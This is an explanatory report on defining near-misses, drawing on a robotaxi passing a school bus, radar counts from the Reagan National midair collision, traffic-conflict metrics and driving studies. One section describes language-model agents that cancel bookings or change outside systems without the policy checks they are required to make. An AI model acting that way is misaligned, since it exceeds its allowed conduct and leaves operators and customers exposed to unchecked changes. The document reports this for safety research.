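# Defining a Near-Miss for AI Systems Without Flagging Everything

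## What counts as a near-miss and why the definition matters

A near-miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. Aviation, nuclear power, chemical plants and hospitals collect near-miss reports, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. The words "could have" make this definition too broad, because almost anything that went well could have gone worse.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what happened next in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An oncoming Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside stopped before any other vehicle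 did and sent a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no. The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which Texas law forbids, but it hit nobody.

The NTSB did not report how close the car came to any child, and it reported no hard braking or swerving. A strict definition that requires a child within a few metres or a last-second manoeuvre therefore excludes this event. A loose definition includes it, because students were boarding and one of them could have stepped into the road. But the loose definition also includes the five other vehicles that passed the bus during that stop, so a single stop produces six near-misses.

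Regulators took such events seriously before January. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025 after a single media report from Atlanta, with no crashes or injuries on file. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and Waymo's software recall that December. Those passes prompted a software update for 3,067 vehicles.

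Near-misses are worth collecting largely because serious accidents are rare, and an organisation that learns only from accidents learns slowly and only after people have been harmed. But Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that reporting thresholds that are too low can swamp a reporting system with material that may or may not be useful.

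### Harm events, near-misses, hazards and precursors

Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, sort events by how far the danger has progressed. A hazard is a property of a system, such as a capability, that makes harm possible. When the hazard meets an environment where it could do damage, they call this a "situation". A near-miss is an event in which the system's interaction with its environment could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one in which that interaction did cause harm.

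In the Austin case, the hazard is a driving system that can pass a stopped school bus. The situation is that system driving on a public street while school buses are running. The pass on 12 January is the candidate near-miss. An example of a harm event comes from a different incident. Evie Blad (2026) reported later that month, in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that a Waymo had struck a child.

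A hazard is a standing condition, while a near-miss is an event that happens at a specific time. A hazard in a car, for example, exists even while the car is parked, so it makes no sense to count how many times it happened in a day.

The term "precursor" can apply at different points on this scale. It covers any event or condition that makes a later accident more likely, or that forms an early part of the path to one. The assistant's wrong answer in Austin was a precursor event. The helicopter route along the Potomac River in Washington, which the NTSB examined in *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), was a precursor condition, present even on days when no helicopter flew. A helicopter following the charted route over the eastern shoreline at the permitted 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below an airplane approaching one of the runways at Reagan National Airport.

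Wei and Heim's definition of a near-miss is hard to apply when the AI system itself prevents the harm. They write that harm failed to follow "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control", and their example is a political deepfake that an AI system made for a user and that social media platforms removed before it spread. But if a robotaxi brakes hard on its own and stops a metre short of a child, most people would call that a near-miss too. The word "generally" leaves room for this case without settling whether it counts. Wei and Heim offer this as a working definition, and they found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025.

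Machine-learning papers also use "near-miss" for an answer that was almost correct. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which a model writes several attempts at each mathematics problem and a second model scores the steps of the failed ones. The method then picks a "near-miss", a failed attempt of fairly typical length whose early steps were mostly sound, and a stronger model rewrites it from the first bad step onward. A safety near-miss, by contrast, has an acceptable outcome but something wrong in how it came about. From here on, this report uses the term only in the safety sense.

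### Why people count near-misses

The best-known collection is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report things that nearly went wrong. Wei and Heim attribute part of its success to the fact that it is run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate airlines, may not use the reports for enforcement except in certain cases. But a similar scheme for American railroads, also run by NASA, signed up only 23 of some 800 companies.

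Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wants AI to follow aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach to reporting. He argues that existing catalogues of AI incidents draw mainly on media reports, and that collecting those reports does not prevent the next incident. Journalists also have little reason to cover a safeguard that worked, so lessons about how someone averted a serious incident tend to stay inside the company.

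The case for studying near-misses draws on the accident pyramid, an idea that goes back to the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich in the 1930s. The pyramid has a few serious accidents at the top, a larger number of minor ones below them, and many events that hurt nobody at the base. A safety team can study the base, where data are plentiful, to prevent accidents at the top, where data are scarce, but this depends mostly on whether the layers share causes.

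The shape of the pyramid also depends on who is measuring. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, or a little over four harmless events for each harmful one. They also cite an estimate that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Some of the difference must come from comparing reported events with all events, and some surely comes from the definition, since a broader one counts more events as near-misses.

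### How far a count can move

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided just short of a runway at Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. A year later, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress several measures of how often aircraft had come close to one another around that airport (*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026).

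Pilots voluntarily reported slightly more than one close call a month between airplanes and helicopters. Radar data showed helicopters on the two river routes coming within 500 feet of an airplane 5.6 times a month. Onboard collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend about 15 times a month. Airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month. The figures cover different periods and areas, so ratios between them are only rough, but a difference in dates alone is unlikely to explain a range from 1 to 390.

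The NTSB's earlier report gives a cleaner comparison because it applied two thresholds to the same 944,179 airline arrivals and departures. There were 15,214 events at one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically, but only 85 at 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically. Tightening the threshold removed more than 99% of the near-misses.

Human review did not settle the number of near-misses either. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automatic FAA system produced 874 reports of potentially risky operations around the airport. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same period. According to Homendy, the reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and an FAA manager conceded that reviewers may differ on what counts as a possible collision. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define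 a close encounter objectively and to create a public database of such encounters.

A better definition would not have been enough. The FAA did not actively monitor the proximity data it had, and air traffic controllers proposed moving the helicopter route after a near midair collision in 2013, without success. Still, without an agreed measure of "too close", the agency had no good way to compare airports or years.

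### Precision, recall and base rate

Engineers have standard terms for how well a rule picks out the events it should find. Suppose a company logs 1,000 trips by its vehicles, and 10 of them contain a real near-miss. The company sets up a trigger, an automatic rule that marks a trip for review when some measurement passes a threshold, and it flags 50 trips.

| | Real near-miss | Ordinary trip | Total |
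|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all trips that contain a real near-miss (10 in 1,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged trips that contain a real near-miss (8 in 50, or 16%). Recall is the share of real near-misses that the trigger flags (8 in 10, or 80%).

Moving the threshold usually trades precision against recall. A stricter setting might flag only 10 trips, 5 of them real, which raises precision to 50% but lowers recall to 50%. If the company instead flags all 1,000 trips, recall is perfect but precision equals the base rate of 1%, and reviewers must check every trip, just as they would without a trigger. When the base rate is low, good precision is hard to reach even with a good trigger.

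A precision of 16% is close to that of a real alarm system. Control towers have an alarm that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft, and Homendy gives an estimate that 81 to 87% of its alerts are a nuisance, which leaves a precision of 13 to 19%. In the half hour before the Washington collision, the alarm was audible behind 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. The controller responded to the last alert within about six seconds, so the false alarms had not made him ignore it, but a high rate of them may dull responses over time.

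Before anyone can calculate precision or recall, someone has to sort the trips into the table's two columns, and how they sort them depends on the definition of a near-miss. Judged by the FAA reviewers' standard, the system that produced 874 reports had a precision of zero as a detector of near midair collisions, but it might have done rather well by a looser one.

### What a language-model agent does

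Unlike vehicles and aircraft, many of the AI systems now in use have no position or speed. A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it can't change anything outside the conversation. An agent is a language model with tools, which are pieces of software that can search a database, send an email or run a program. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This loop repeats until the task is finished. The transcript, which some papers call a trajectory, records every message, tool call and result in order.

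A mutating tool call changes the state of an outside system instead of only reading information from it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of an airline's cancellation tool that checks whether a reservation exists and then cancels it. The airline's policy may forbid the cancellation because of the fare class or because the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The tool does not check the policy, so the cancellation goes through without an error message.

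Suppose the agent cancels a booking without looking up the fare, and the fare happens to allow it. The customer is content and the database is correct, so only the transcript shows that the agent skipped a required check. *PolicyGuide* (2026), following Rabinovich and colleagues, calls this kind of case a "near miss": the agent changes an outside system without first making a check that policy requires, but the task still ends correctly. In airline tasks that ended correctly, 25.4% of the changes made by one common type of agent lacked such a check, and measuring distance or time would not have detected any of them.

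### Five places to draw the line

Engineers, regulators and researchers have put the boundary between a near-miss and ordinary operation in five main places.

- On the closeness view, a near-miss happens when two things come too near each other in distance or time.
- On the emergency-response view, it happens when someone or something has to brake, swerve or otherwise step in at the last moment to prevent harm.
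- On the probability view, it happens when an event raises the chance of harm above some level, however calm the event looked.
- On the safeguard view, it happens when a check, rule, device or person that should have stood in the way of harm fails or plays no part, even if all ends well.
- On the judgement view, a near-miss is whatever a reporter or regulator decides to record as one.

Aviation has used the judgement view. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* explains that the FAA counted a near midair collision whenever a pilot or other crew member believed one had occurred, no matter how far apart the aircraft actually were.

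The same event can be a near-miss under some of these views and not others, as with the bus in Austin. Under the emergency-response view, it does not count on the facts so far, because nobody braked or swerved. Applying the closeness view requires the distance to the nearest child. Applying the probability view requires knowing how often children step out from behind a stopped bus and how well the robotaxi would have reacted. Under the safeguard view, it is clearly a near-miss, because the car was right to stop and ask, but the person responsible for catching the mistake made it.

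## Near-miss as closeness in distance or time

Most of the argument about the closeness view concerns which quantity to measure, in metres or in seconds, and where to put the threshold.

### Why measure closeness at all

A measurement does not depend on who was watching. Two analysts who apply the same threshold to the same radar recording get the same count, and analysts at another airport can repeat the exercise and compare results. Measuring also takes little extra work. A driverless car already has to track the position and speed of everything around it to drive, so its computer can work out the gaps on every trip, including the many that nobody would think to report.

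People can leave many near-misses unreported. According to the NTSB's final report on the collision near Reagan National, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the Army's near-miss system held 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near the airport. The battalion that flew the helicopter had no hazard reports about the Washington routes. Yet military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on those routes in the 13 months before the collision, and radar shows helicopters there passing within 500 feet of airplanes several times a month.

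Some crews may have chosen not to report close encounters, but others could not have known about them. Homendy told Congress that a pilot whose aircraft has no collision-avoidance system may never learn that it set off an alarm in an airliner. One helicopter operator that did find out changed its procedures. Radar records encounters even when pilots are unaware of them, and it also shows where they happen. A map that analysts drew after the accident shows several clusters of close encounters, one of which covers the place where the two aircraft collided.

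### Distance, time and braking

The simplest measure is distance. It suits traffic control, where a controller needs a minimum spacing to aim for, and it doesn't require predicting what either party will do next. But distance means little without speed. Cars on a two-lane road routinely pass within a couple of metres of oncoming traffic, and a metre is a generous gap in a car park.

Time-to-collision (TTC) brings speed in. The traffic engineer John Hayward proposed it in 1972, in a paper on how to identify near-misses, at a time when observers at junctions were counting brake lights and swerves by eye. TTC is the number of seconds until two road users collide if both keep their present speed and path. For one car following another, the formula is:

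TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

A car that is 30 m behind a slower one and gaining on it at 10 m/s has a time-to-collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. TTC changes during an encounter, so analysts usually take the lowest value.

Post-encroachment time (PET), which Brian Allen and colleagues set out in 1978, suits encounters where paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a conflict point and another reaching it. If a car clears a crossing and a cyclist rides over the same spot 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds. The analyst needs only two clock readings and no assumption about speed. But PET can only be measured once the encounter is over, and it can make a frightening event look minor. A driver who stops half a metre from a cyclist and moves off four seconds later has a PET of about four seconds.

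Required deceleration asks how hard a driver must brake to avoid a crash. Cooper and Ferguson used it in 1976 in a simulation of traffic at T-junctions. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* sheds a closing speed *v* over a distance of v² ÷ 2a. Setting that distance equal to the gap and solving for *a* gives:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

Since the gap equals closing speed multiplied by TTC, the required deceleration also equals closing speed ÷ (2 × TTC). At any fixed TTC, the driver must therefore brake harder in proportion to the closing speed, so the same threshold in seconds can mean gentle braking at a low closing speed and hard braking at a high one.

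### How much thresholds vary

AgentDrive, a January 2026 benchmark of simulated driving scenarios for AI agents, uses a TTC of 1.0 second as its threshold for a near-miss and 0.5 seconds for "unsafe". The US Federal Highway Administration's software for counting conflicts in simulated traffic defaults to a TTC of 1.5 seconds combined with a PET of up to 5 seconds. Researchers who study car-following have used TTC thresholds as high as 4 seconds. For required deceleration, a common cut-off is about 3.4 m/s², which American highway designers treat as braking that most drivers find comfortable.

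These thresholds serve different purposes. A researcher who wants enough events for statistics will choose a looser threshold than a company that plans to have someone watch every video. But papers often report "near-misses" or "conflicts" without that context, and a count at 1 second measures something different from a count at 4 seconds. The evidence is mixed on how well any of these thresholds predicts crashes.

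### Two cars with the same TTC

Three simple cases show what the formulas catch and miss.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car creeping towards a wall | 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| Car approaching stopped traffic | 20 m | 20 m/s | 1 s | 10 m/s² |
| Tailgater, both cars at 30 m/s | 5 m | 0 m/s | infinite | 0 m/s² |

A car creeping towards a wall as it parks and a car doing 72 km/h towards stopped traffic 20 m ahead can both have a time to collision (TTC) of exactly 1 second, so a rule based only on TTC must treat them alike. The parking driver needs only a touch of the brake, and a misjudgment would scuff the bumper. The driver of the faster car would have to brake fully at once, about as hard as a good car can manage on a dry road. If that driver takes one second to react, the car covers the whole 20 m before braking begins.

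Required deceleration separates them by a factor of 20, but it fails to detect the danger of the tailgater, who is 5 m behind the car ahead at 108 km/h. Because both cars are moving at the same speed, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, so this is the safest of the three cases by either formula.

Tailgating is safe only while the leading driver keeps going. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 5 m apart, when the leading driver brakes at 6 m/s². The tailgater brakes equally hard one second later. By then the gap has shrunk by 3 m and the cars are closing at 6 m/s, so they collide a third of a second later. The tailgater would have needed a 30 m gap to stop in time.

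### Conditions that remove routine closeness

A minimum closing speed is the easiest condition to add to a TTC rule. If analysts ignore anything below, say, 3 m/s, the rule no longer flags the parking car or most queueing traffic. But a fixed minimum can also exclude slow events that matter, since a car rolling at walking pace can badly injure a small child.

A condition on severity handles that better because it can account for what the car might hit as well as how fast. Required deceleration is a partial version of this condition, since it measures how hard the crash would be to avoid but not how much harm it would do.

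Swedish researchers came to a similar view through experience. Their technique for observing conflicts at junctions first used a fixed limit of 1.5 seconds, and they later replaced it with a limit that rises with speed. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, also has a sliding limit. It uses one to settle which sudden cut-ins by other vehicles the system must be able to avoid hitting, namely those that leave a TTC longer than:

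closing speed ÷ 12 + 0.35 seconds

(with speed in m/s). This corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay. The limit is 0.43 seconds at a closing speed of 1 m/s and about 2 seconds at 20 m/s. The regulation does not define near-misses, but its formula would be a reasonable threshold for them. It would exclude the car at the wall and include the one approaching stopped traffic, although both have the same TTC.

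Requiring a collision course excludes more routine closeness than any other condition. Two cars driving towards each other in their own lanes, each at 25 m/s and 25 m apart, will close the gap in half a second and pass without colliding, as almost all oncoming cars do. Hayward's definition already includes this requirement because it refers to the paths of both road users, but a program that divides distance by closing speed without checking whether the paths overlap will flag every oncoming car. The check also depends on accurate path predictions, since a straight-line prediction on a bend puts oncoming traffic in the wrong lane.

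### The constant-speed assumption

TTC misses the tailgater because it is calculated as if nobody will change speed. The same assumption also creates false alarms when a driver is already braking and nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a driver brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops 2 m behind a stationary car. When the gap is 4 m, the moving car is still travelling at about 2.8 m/s, so its TTC is 1.4 seconds, below the 1.5-second default in the highway agency's software. With the same braking, a driver who stops 1 m behind the other car reaches a minimum TTC of 1.0 second, AgentDrive's threshold for a near-miss.

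Analysts can allow for braking by including each vehicle's current acceleration in the calculation. That removes many false alarms from ordinary stops but still misses the tailgater, because neither car is braking yet. Catching tailgating requires a different measure, such as headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. The tailgater's headway is 0.17 seconds. But headway can also flag routine driving on busy motorways, where drivers follow one another closely for hours.

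Aircraft designers ran into the same difficulty. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry, issues alerts based largely on time, calculated by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. Two aircraft drifting slowly together could get very close before this time became short, so the designers added a minimum distance that triggers an alert however slow the approach.

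According to the NTSB, the FAA's automatic system for finding risky encounters looks at every pair of aircraft that come within 8.33 nautical miles of each other and calculates an index from their current distance, projected closest distance and closing speed. It sends encounters past a threshold on the index to human reviewers. Around Reagan National it sent about 24 a month, while a simple distance rule of one nautical mile and 400 feet picked out 390 a month between airplanes and helicopters alone. The periods differ, but adding projected distance and closing speed reduced the encounters to a number people could review. It is harder to tell whether the system kept the right ones, because the reviewers were mostly checking for broken rules.

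### Two official distances in American aviation

US aviation has two official uses for distance, which are easy to confuse. One is the separation minimum, the spacing that controllers must maintain between aircraft. In the airspace around Reagan National, the normal radar rule requires a jet and a helicopter to be either at least 1.5 miles apart laterally or at least 500 feet apart vertically. A controller who suspects a loss of separation must file a report. The minimum includes a good deal of slack, so aircraft can lose separation without nearly hitting each other.

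A near midair collision is supposed to be more serious. The FAA defines it as an incident in which two aircraft could collide because they are less than 500 feet apart, or in which a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed, at any distance. An inspector then rates the risk.

The 500-foot rule still requires judgment, because two aircraft 400 feet apart may not qualify if a reviewer sees no possibility of collision. There is a case for including the pilot's report, since a pilot may notice a sudden turn or a misunderstanding on the radio that a distance measurement would miss. But the total then depends on which pilots file reports.

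The FAA's database held 30 near midair collisions around Reagan National from January 1987 to March 2021, or fewer than one a year. Inspectors rated three of them critical and 24 potential. Radar data later showed 348 encounters in which an airplane and a helicopter came within 500 feet of each other, on just two helicopter routes and over a much shorter period. Not all of those would have met the full definition of a near midair collision, but the database surely missed many events that deserved at least a look.

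### What the Washington data showed

After the collision in January 2025, investigators asked for figures on how often aircraft had come close to each other. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that the first estimates conflicted with later ones. The NTSB set up a group to sort out the sources. These are the main radar counts in the final report, all for encounters between airplanes and helicopters.

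| Rule | Period | Events | Stated monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile laterally and 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390.1 |
| Under 600 ft laterally and 400 ft vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 ft laterally and 200 ft vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Within 1,000 ft, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 4,067 | 65.6 |
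| Within 500 ft, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 | 5.6 |

The loosest rule flags 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures in its period, or about one in 62. The 85 events are 0.009% of the total. The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, which appears to be an error.

The shape of the zone a near-miss rule covers matters as well as its size. The rule with the 600-foot lateral limit catches more than twice as many events as the one with the 1,500-foot limit, because it allows twice the vertical gap. Helicopters near the airport often flew low beneath airplanes that were coming in to land, so frequently only height separated them. A rule written for aircraft at the same altitude would have fit this traffic poorly. All 85 events under the 200-foot vertical limit involved an arriving airplane.

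The counts for Routes 1 and 4 come from a different radar analysis. January 2018 to February 2025 is 86 months, but both monthly rates correspond to only about 62 months of data. The analysts may have left out two years, which would explain the difference, but this is a guess. Over all 86 months, the rates would be about 47 and 4 a month. The general picture is the same either way, but anyone comparing these rates with another airport's would need to resolve the discrepancy first.

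### How visual separation hid the encounters

The radar rule of 1.5 miles or 500 feet has an exception called visual separation. The controller can approve it if a pilot tells them that they can see the other aircraft and will keep clear of it. The FAA sets no minimum distance under visual separation.

Around Reagan National, this exception was routine. A former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to keep themselves apart "99% of the time" because of how the helicopter routes ran. Applying the radar rule to every helicopter would have often delayed helicopters and forced more airliners to abandon their landings.

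All 15,214 encounters under the loosest rule were closer than 1.5 miles laterally and 500 feet vertically, so each would have been a loss of separation if the radar rule had applied. Under visual separation, there was no minimum distance. Controllers therefore filed only 90 mandatory reports about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in the eleven years to March 2024, or roughly eight a year.

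The radar counts do not show which encounters took place under visual separation, so we cannot say exactly how many it kept out of the official figures, but it very probably accounts for most of the difference. Underreporting explains some of the rest. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that losses of separation were common, that most went unreported and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". Her examples concerned spacing between arriving and departing airplanes, but managers who discouraged those reports are unlikely to have welcomed other kinds.

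Leaving out encounters under visual separation is a sensible way to remove routine closeness if the pilot can see the other aircraft and is steering around it, because 800 feet may then be safe. But pilots did not always have the other aircraft in sight. An Army instructor admitted to requesting visual separation before he had spotted the traffic, when he knew it was far away and expected to see it soon, and said he couldn't be the only one who did this. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor pilot twice said that he had the airplane in sight and the controller twice approved visual separation, but the crew did not know that a collision was coming.

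An exception like this needs an independent check. Analysts could have kept the encounters in the count, marked which ones happened under visual separation, and examined whether those were any safer. Instead, the exception removed the distance limit and left no measure of how well pilots were keeping clear.

### Why nobody acted on the data

CBS News reported that Homendy asked why the danger had come to light only after people had died. Part of the answer is that the FAA's national monitoring did not single out Reagan National for collision risk, because the FAA analyzed all of an airport's traffic together and did not examine helicopters separately.

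TCAS data were even more reassuring. The system gives two levels of warning: a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to another aircraft, and a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. From February 2020 to February 2025, flights near Reagan National had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257.

That ranking was misleading, because TCAS does not issue resolution advisories to a descending airplane below 900 feet, a limit its designers set to avoid nuisance alarms in normal landings. The worst conflicts with helicopters around Reagan National happened below that height. On the night of the collision, the airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but never got an instruction to climb. Traffic advisories continue at low altitude. In the data available for 2021 to 2024,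 helicopters set off 111 of them a month, compared with 1.6 resolution advisories. However, about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save traffic advisories to the systems analysts relied on.

A better trade-off between nuisance alarms and missed conflicts may be possible. Homendy reported that in simulations of the accident with a newer collision-avoidance system, allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%. The simulations covered only that accident, so they do not measure how many extra alarms the change would cause in ordinary landings. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether the change is feasible.

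The people who might have recognised the pattern also lacked access to the data that showed it. PSA, the airline whose jet was in the collision, had a working safety programme but no access to the radar data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in the main data-sharing scheme or gather flight data from its own helicopters for safety monitoring. FAA staff reviewed encounters without involving the companies and crews concerned.

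Tower controllers saw the danger without needing the 15,214 data points. They asked for the helicopter route to be moved and proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots where conflicts were most likely. The FAA rejected the hotspots, saying they are for movements on the ground. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists among the probable causes the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations, and an overreliance on visual separation.

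Most of the 15,214 near-misses were probably routine, in the sense that the routes brought aircraft that close by design and both crews were managing it. At 390 a month, there were too many for any office to investigate one by one. The 85 closest came to about two a month, so someone could have studied each of those and used the larger count to map where the routes and the landing paths met. The FAA was not using either threshold before the accident.

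### The definition still to come

The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter but did not propose a distance, and the Washington figures suggest that one number would not be enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ALERT Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, has sections on close proximity encounters and on notifying people about them.

On 4 August 2026, Marine One, the presidential helicopter, was leaving the area near the White House with President Trump on board as a regional jet took off from Reagan National. A radio problem had kept controllers from getting advance notice of the helicopter's departure, according to Air Data News' *Marine One radio failure preceded close encounter with Envoy E175*. The FAA said that neither aircraft was on a collision course, but it opened a review because they had come closer than the rules allowed, as Aviation Today's *Global Aviation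 Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) reports. A definition based on required spacing includes this event, but one that requires a collision course excludes it, along with any lessons from the radio failure. When Aviation Today published its account later that month, 51 of the NTSB's 52 recommendations were still open. The NTSB had closed its request to shut the helicopter route in 2025, so its request for a definition must still have been open.

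## Near-miss as an emergency response

On the emergency-response view, a small gap becomes a near-miss only when someone has to act urgently to prevent harm. Motorists follow each other closely and cyclists ride between parked cars every day, and nearly always everyone adjusts a little and carries on. A hard swerve shows that these small adjustments were not enough. The view also excludes most routine close encounters without anyone having to set a distance threshold. For example, a driver creeping towards a wall in a car park doesn't need to slam on the brakes.

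Encounters with pedestrians provide some evidence for this view. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) cites a 2016 study by Tageldin and Sayed, in which signs of sudden evasive action identified pedestrian conflicts, and their severity, better than time-to-collision (TTC) did.

### Near-crashes and critical incidents

The best-known definition comes from *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006), for which Virginia Tech researchers fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars around Washington and recorded about two million miles of ordinary driving. The study defines a near-crash as "any circumstance that requires a rapid, evasive maneuver by the subject vehicle" to avoid a crash. A manoeuvre by another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal also counts. The manoeuvre is rapid if the steering, braking or accelerating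 "approaches the limits of the vehicle capabilities".

The word "requires" excludes a swerve that nobody needed to make. The phrase about limits is less strict than it sounds. A later study from National Academies Press gives braking above 0.5 g as an example (1 g is 9.8 m/s²), and a good car on a dry road can brake at about 1 g, so about half of its braking capacity is enough.

The critical incident ranks below the near-crash and has two forms. In a crash-relevant conflict, someone takes avoiding action milder than a rapid evasive manoeuvre but stronger than that driver's normal steering or braking. In a proximity conflict, two parties come extraordinarily close and nobody reacts, apparently because nobody has noticed. The study collected 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents, so a definition that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre includes about one in twelve of these events.

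A larger successor, known as SHRP 2, followed more than 3,100 drivers between 2010 and 2013. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, list its four criteria for a near-crash:

- The event was not a crash.
- Nobody planned the manoeuvre that caused the conflict, unless it led to a conflict they did not expect.
- At least one party had to take evasive action to avoid a crash.
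- That action had to be rapid. As a guide, there are often two seconds or less between the start of the reaction and the potential impact.

An aggressive lane change is therefore not a near-crash by itself, but it becomes one if the driver cuts in on a car they had not seen and someone has to brake hard. The two-second guide also shifts attention from how hard the vehicle had to maneuver to how little time was left.

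### What video reviewers agree on

In both studies, software searched the recordings for sharp movements, and people then watched the video. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports a dozen such searches over 5.5 million trip files. In the 100-Car study, reviewers saw a minute of driving before each flagged movement and half a minute after it. They first decided whether anyone had made an evasive manoeuvre. If so, they judged whether it was necessary to avoid a crash, appropriate but not necessary, or inappropriate. If not, they judged whether the driver was aware of the situation.

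Fourteen reviewers took three tests of 20 clips each and agreed with expert reviewers 88.4% of the time on average. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65. But the reviewers only had to judge whether a clip contained a safety-relevant event, which is easier than judging how serious it was.

McClafferty and Walker tested whether three experienced reviewers would agree on the severity of near-crashes, using a four-level scale. With almost no guidance, all three chose the same level for 22% of 76 events. When an oncoming car drifted over the centre line and the driver steered slightly to avoid it, one reviewer gave the event the lowest severity and another the highest. After training and with detailed written criteria, all three agreed on 32% of 100 new events, and at least two agreed on 85%. Three people choosing among four levels at random would produce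 at least one matching pair 62.5% of the time, so the 85% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement was worst for events involving pedestrians and cyclists.

None of these figures shows how often reviewers agree on whether an event is a near-crash or an incident, the distinction that matters most for a count. In 2006, Dingus and colleagues concluded that purely quantitative criteria for making this distinction were "not currently feasible", because the vehicle movements in near-crashes were almost identical to those in common, harmless driving.

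### The Swedish traffic conflict technique

Researchers at Lund University developed a more exact version of the emergency-response view in the 1970s, for observers standing at road junctions. In the current manual, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), Laureshyn and Várhelyi require a collision course, meaning that the road users will collide unless one of them acts. The observer then notes two things about whoever acts first, at the moment they begin to brake or swerve:

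- Time-to-accident is the number of seconds left before the collision would have happened.
- Conflicting speed is how fast that person was travelling.

Observers usually calculate time-to-accident by estimating the distance to the collision point and dividing it by speed, because distance is easier to judge by eye than time. A driver travelling at 50 km/h who brakes 15 m from the collision point has a time-to-accident of 1.1 seconds.

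A chart combines the two values into a severity level, with the boundary for a serious conflict at level 26. In the manual's worked example, an encounter with 1.1 seconds left reaches level 26 at 32 km/h but only level 25 at 10 km/h. The boundary is based on a car's ability to stop on dry asphalt, so the time limit rises with speed. For example, a car braking at 8 m/s² can stop with 0.43 seconds left at 25 km/h but needs 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h.

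The technique measures the situation when the response began, regardless of how violent the response was. A calm driver who brakes late therefore scores higher than a nervous driver who brakes hard with four seconds to spare.

Scoring severity by the speed of whoever reacts first works less well for pedestrians and cyclists. They often react first, and their low speed then lowers the score even if the other party is a fast car. Pedestrians can also stop or jump back almost instantly, so a car's stopping distance is a poor guide to how much danger they were in. One proposed fix is to use the car's speed in every conflict with a pedestrian, regardless of who reacts.

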